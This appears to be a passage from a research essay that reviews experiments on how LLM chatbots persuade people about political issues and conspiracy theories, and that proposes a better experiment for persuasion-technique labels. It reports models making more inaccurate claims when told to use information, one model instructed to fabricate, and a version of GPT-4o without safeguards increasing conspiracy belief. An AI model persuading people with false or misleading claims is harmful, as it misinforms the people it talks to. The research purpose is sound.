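Defenders of these ratings cite the finding that people who rate a message as more persuasive also tend to be more persuaded, with an average correlation of 0.41 across 40 cases. But that correlation compares people, so it doesn't establish that the higher-rated of two messages is more persuasive. Suppose three people rate message A at 6, 7 and 8 out of 10 and change their beliefs by 4, 5 and 6 points. Three others rate message B at 5, 6 and 7 and change by 5, 6 and 7 points. Across all six people, the ratings correlate with belief change at 0.45, yet message B changed beliefs more on average despite its lower average rating.

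Blumenau and Lauderdale had more success. In a second experiment, judgements of which arguments were more persuasive strongly predicted how far those arguments changed other people's attitudes. Their arguments may have varied more in quality than typical pairs of messages, which often differ in a single feature. Ratings might then be accurate enough to identify a terrible argument but not the better of two decent ones. The pairwise scores that Pauli and colleagues collected from annotators would need a similar test against attitude change before anyone treated them as a measure of influence.

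### Telling chatbots to use information

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on how chatbots persuade. In three studies with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 LLMs argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues in more than 91,000 conversations. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

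Random assignment determined which issue people discussed, which model they talked to, whether it had extra training in persuasion, whether it used information about them, and which strategy its instructions described. Of the eight sets of instructions, one emphasised facts and evidence, and four others called for storytelling, appeals to social norms, a parliamentary style of debate, or moral reframing (linking the position to the listener's own values). A sixth described deep canvassing (drawing out someone's views before arguing). The seventh let the model choose among all of these, and the eighth, a basic version, told it only to be as persuasive as possible.

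The instructions to use information worked best, moving people by 10.60 points compared with a control group, against 8.34 for the basic instructions. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instructions. The differences are modest, as the research on human-written messages would suggest. The basic instructions achieved nearly 80% of the effect of the best ones. The political experiments by Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that the ranking may also depend on the model.

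Hackenburg and colleagues also had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in every conversation. The number of claims was not randomised, so comparing individual conversations would again be confounded, because a participant who keeps objecting may draw out more claims. The researchers therefore averaged the claims and the attitudes for each set of instructions, since the instructions were randomly assigned. Instructions that produced more claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77, and each additional claim went with an extra 0.30 points of attitude change. The interval around the correlation was very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99.

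This is better evidence than an ordinary correlation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims. Instructions to tell stories lead to both fewer claims and more stories, and either could explain a difference in persuasion. Another result from the study suggests that claims are only part of the explanation. In one form of extra training, a second model picked whichever of at least 12 candidate replies it predicted would be most persuasive. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.32 points but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain.

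Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested the role of information differently, by limiting the length and speed of the AI's messages. Without restrictions, the AI wrote 294 words per message almost instantly and beat elite competitive debaters. When the researchers made it write about 55 words and take about 92 seconds per message, as the debaters did, its claims fell from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Its effect on attitudes fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%, and it only tied with debaters who had received coaching.

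Cutting two-thirds of the claims therefore removed less than a third of the effect, so later claims probably add less than earlier ones. Under the restriction, participants' ratings of how much they learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, but they also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, so information wasn't the only thing that changed. The experiment shows that long, fast messages help persuade people, plausibly because of the information they contain, but it can't separate the effect of the number of claims from the effects of length and speed.

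### The cost in accuracy

Asking models for more information made them less accurate. In the 2025 studies, a search-enabled LLM rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 78% under other instructions and 62% under the instructions to use information. GPT-4.5's share fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another. The instructions were assigned at random, so they caused these drops.

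GPT-4o also made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than ten otherwise. If these figures are rounded to 25 and ten, participants got about twice as many accurate claims (16 instead of eight) but more than four times as many inaccurate ones (nine instead of two).

It's less clear whether the false claims made the models more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test. In the 2026 experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with attitude change. Participants also seemed largely unable to tell them apart, since a persuader's share of inaccurate claims correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. If so,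 a "logical appeal" can persuade just as well when its premises are false.

### Removing the facts from conversations about conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed information rather than adding it. They asked 1,290 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and rate their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 then argued against the theory. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of eight conditions, most of which changed a single feature of the original procedure.

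| Condition | What changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing: the AI gave reasons and evidence against the theory | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI had instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants were told they were debating the AI | 11.9 |
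| Abstracted Summary | The statement people rated left out the evidence they had cited | 13.3 |
| Belief-First Rating | People rated their belief before elaborating on their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The AI had instructions to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts condition clearly differed from the baseline. Costello and colleagues conclude that the conversations work mainly by supplying relevant counterevidence. A second experiment, with GPT-5.2 and 903 people, supports this. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, compared with 1.4 after an unrelated chat. A single tailored message lowered belief by 11.8 points, so rapport built up over several exchanges can't be the main cause.

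The stated source doesn't seem to matter much either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with an LLM. The researchers told participants at random that it was either an AI tool or a human expert, and found no significant difference between the two groups.

The comparison between Just-the-Facts and the baseline is the most useful one for technique coding, because Just-the-Facts removes the instruction to persuade but keeps the information. The reductions were almost the same, but the estimate is imprecise. The instruction to persuade could plausibly have increased the reduction by up to 3.7 points or decreased it by up to 4.9. With these group sizes, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half the baseline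 effect.

The No Facts condition also changed more than the use of facts. GPT-4o rated the AI's first messages on 16 strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. Compared with the baseline, No Facts messages were 1.90 standard deviations lower on facts and evidence but 1.83 higher on stories, metaphors and examples. Some of the loss could have come from the stories, if people found them irritating or irrelevant. An AI that used fewer facts without adding anything in their place would be a cleaner comparison.

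The Concise condition casts doubt on whether the sheer number of claims matters here. Shorter replies reduced the claims per conversation from 26.2 to 17.7. At 0.30 points per claim, as in the political studies, belief should have fallen by about 2.6 points less than in the baseline. After adjustment for initial belief, it fell by 2.7 points more, and the interval around that difference excludes a fall 2.6 points smaller than the baseline's. The concise replies contained more claims per 100 words (3.0 instead of 2.1), so the AI may have dropped the weaker points. Conspiracy theories and policies are different subjects, but the number of claims evidently does not measure influence in every setting.

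### What follows for labels on explanations

These results support part of the broad view that explanation is a kind of persuasion. An AI instructed only to inform changed firmly held beliefs about as much as one instructed to persuade. A judge using the 40-technique list would probably label both AIs' replies "logical appeal", and on this evidence the label would mark a real influence in both cases. Information clearly can change beliefs, so such labels shouldn't be dismissed just because a reply only provides information.

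However, none of these experiments measured the effect of an ordinary explanation, such as an answer to someone who asks why bread goes stale. Everyone in the conspiracy experiments believed the theory, and the AI gave them counterarguments even when it had no instruction to persuade, so they were in Ben's position rather than Ana's. The political studies are even less informative about ordinary explanation, because every model had instructions to argue for a position.

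The results don't support the any-technique rate either. The No Facts messages were full of stories and appeals to empathy, which are also on lists of persuasion techniques. A judge would probably flag nearly all of these messages and nearly all of the baseline messages, so the rate would be near 100% in both conditions. It would not show the largest difference in the experiment, which is that the No Facts messages reduced belief only about a third as much as the baseline messages.

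Whether the influence is objectionable is a separate question. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. A version of the model without its usual safeguards raised belief as effectively as it lowered it. Both kinds of conversation could receive the same labels and change belief equally, but arguing against the theories would leave most people better informed, while arguing for them would mislead people. To tell the two apart, an annotator has to check the chatbot's claims and look for important facts it left out.

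Disclosure might also help to identify objectionable influence, because it may weaken the effect of manipulation more than that of good evidence. In the Overt condition, people knew that the AI wanted to change their minds, and their beliefs still fell by 9.1 points. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, pointing out a manipulative chatbot's tactics removed most of its effect. The two warnings differed too much for this comparison to settle the question, but researchers could test the hypothesis by giving the same warning about a chatbot that offers good evidence and one that manipulates.

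### A more decisive experiment

To find out what technique labels measure, researchers could present the same facts in different ways. For each topic, they would start with a fixed list of verified facts and randomly assign people to one of four conditions:

- **No message:** an unrelated text of similar length.
- **Neutral explanation:** the facts, with no recommendation.
- **Advocacy:** the same facts, arranged to support a stated conclusion.
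- **Added technique:** the neutral explanation with one technique, such as fear, added through a matched rewrite.

Comparing the neutral explanation with no message would show how much the facts alone persuade people. Comparing advocacy with the neutral explanation would show what arguing for a conclusion adds, and the last condition would show what a single technique adds. None of the experiments above makes all these comparisons while holding the facts constant.

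Fixed texts would be better than live conversations here, because a chatbot that responds to each person will change the facts it uses. The texts would be less persuasive, since a single message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation in the political studies and an estimated 79% in the second conspiracy experiment. That loss seems acceptable because researchers would know exactly what people read.

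The participants should include people who accept the conclusion, like Ana, people who doubt it, like Ben, and people with no view. Because Ana already accepts the conclusion, the experiment should measure whether she becomes more certain than the facts justify. Some topics should use facts that are true but selective, like those of McKenna's historian, so that accurate sentences can support a misleading conclusion.

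Testing whether readers' beliefs are accurate would help distinguish informing people from pushing them. Suppose a medicine prevents two heart attacks for every 100 people who take it. After reading either a neutral or a frightening explanation, participants would estimate that number and say whether they would take the medicine. If readers of the neutral version guess two and readers of the frightening version guess 20, the added fear has distorted beliefs, even if both groups are equally willing to take the medicine. The researchers should also ask about facts that the advocacy version played down, such as side effects.

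The experiment would need many texts as well as many people. Suppose a technique adds two points on average, but its effect varies from one pair of texts to another with a standard deviation of three points. Ten pairs would be too few to detect the average effect reliably, however many people took part. The experiment would need at least 18 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it.

A delayed follow-up would show whether the change lasts, but it would be expensive. In the political studies, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. If attitudes varied by 18 points around the level predicted from people's initial ratings, the researchers would need about 1,300 people per condition to detect a two-point effect on the day, and about 8,000 to detect it a month later if it had shrunk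 to 0.8 points. They could reduce the cost by following up only the neutral-explanation and no-message groups, because the expected difference between them is larger.

Annotators and LLM judges who didn't know the conditions would then label every text using the usual list. The table shows what three possible results would mean for those labels.

| Neutral explanation compared with no message | Added technique compared with neutral explanation | What it would mean |
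|---|---|---|
| Changes beliefs | Adds nothing | The facts do the work, and labels for the added technique don't identify extra influence |
| Changes beliefs | Changes them further | Both kinds of label mark influence, so researchers should report them separately |
| Changes nothing | Changes beliefs | Labels on plain explanation are false alarms, at least as signs of influence |

Researchers should report results separately for people who began with doubts and people who didn't, because neutral facts could change Ben's mind but not Ana's.
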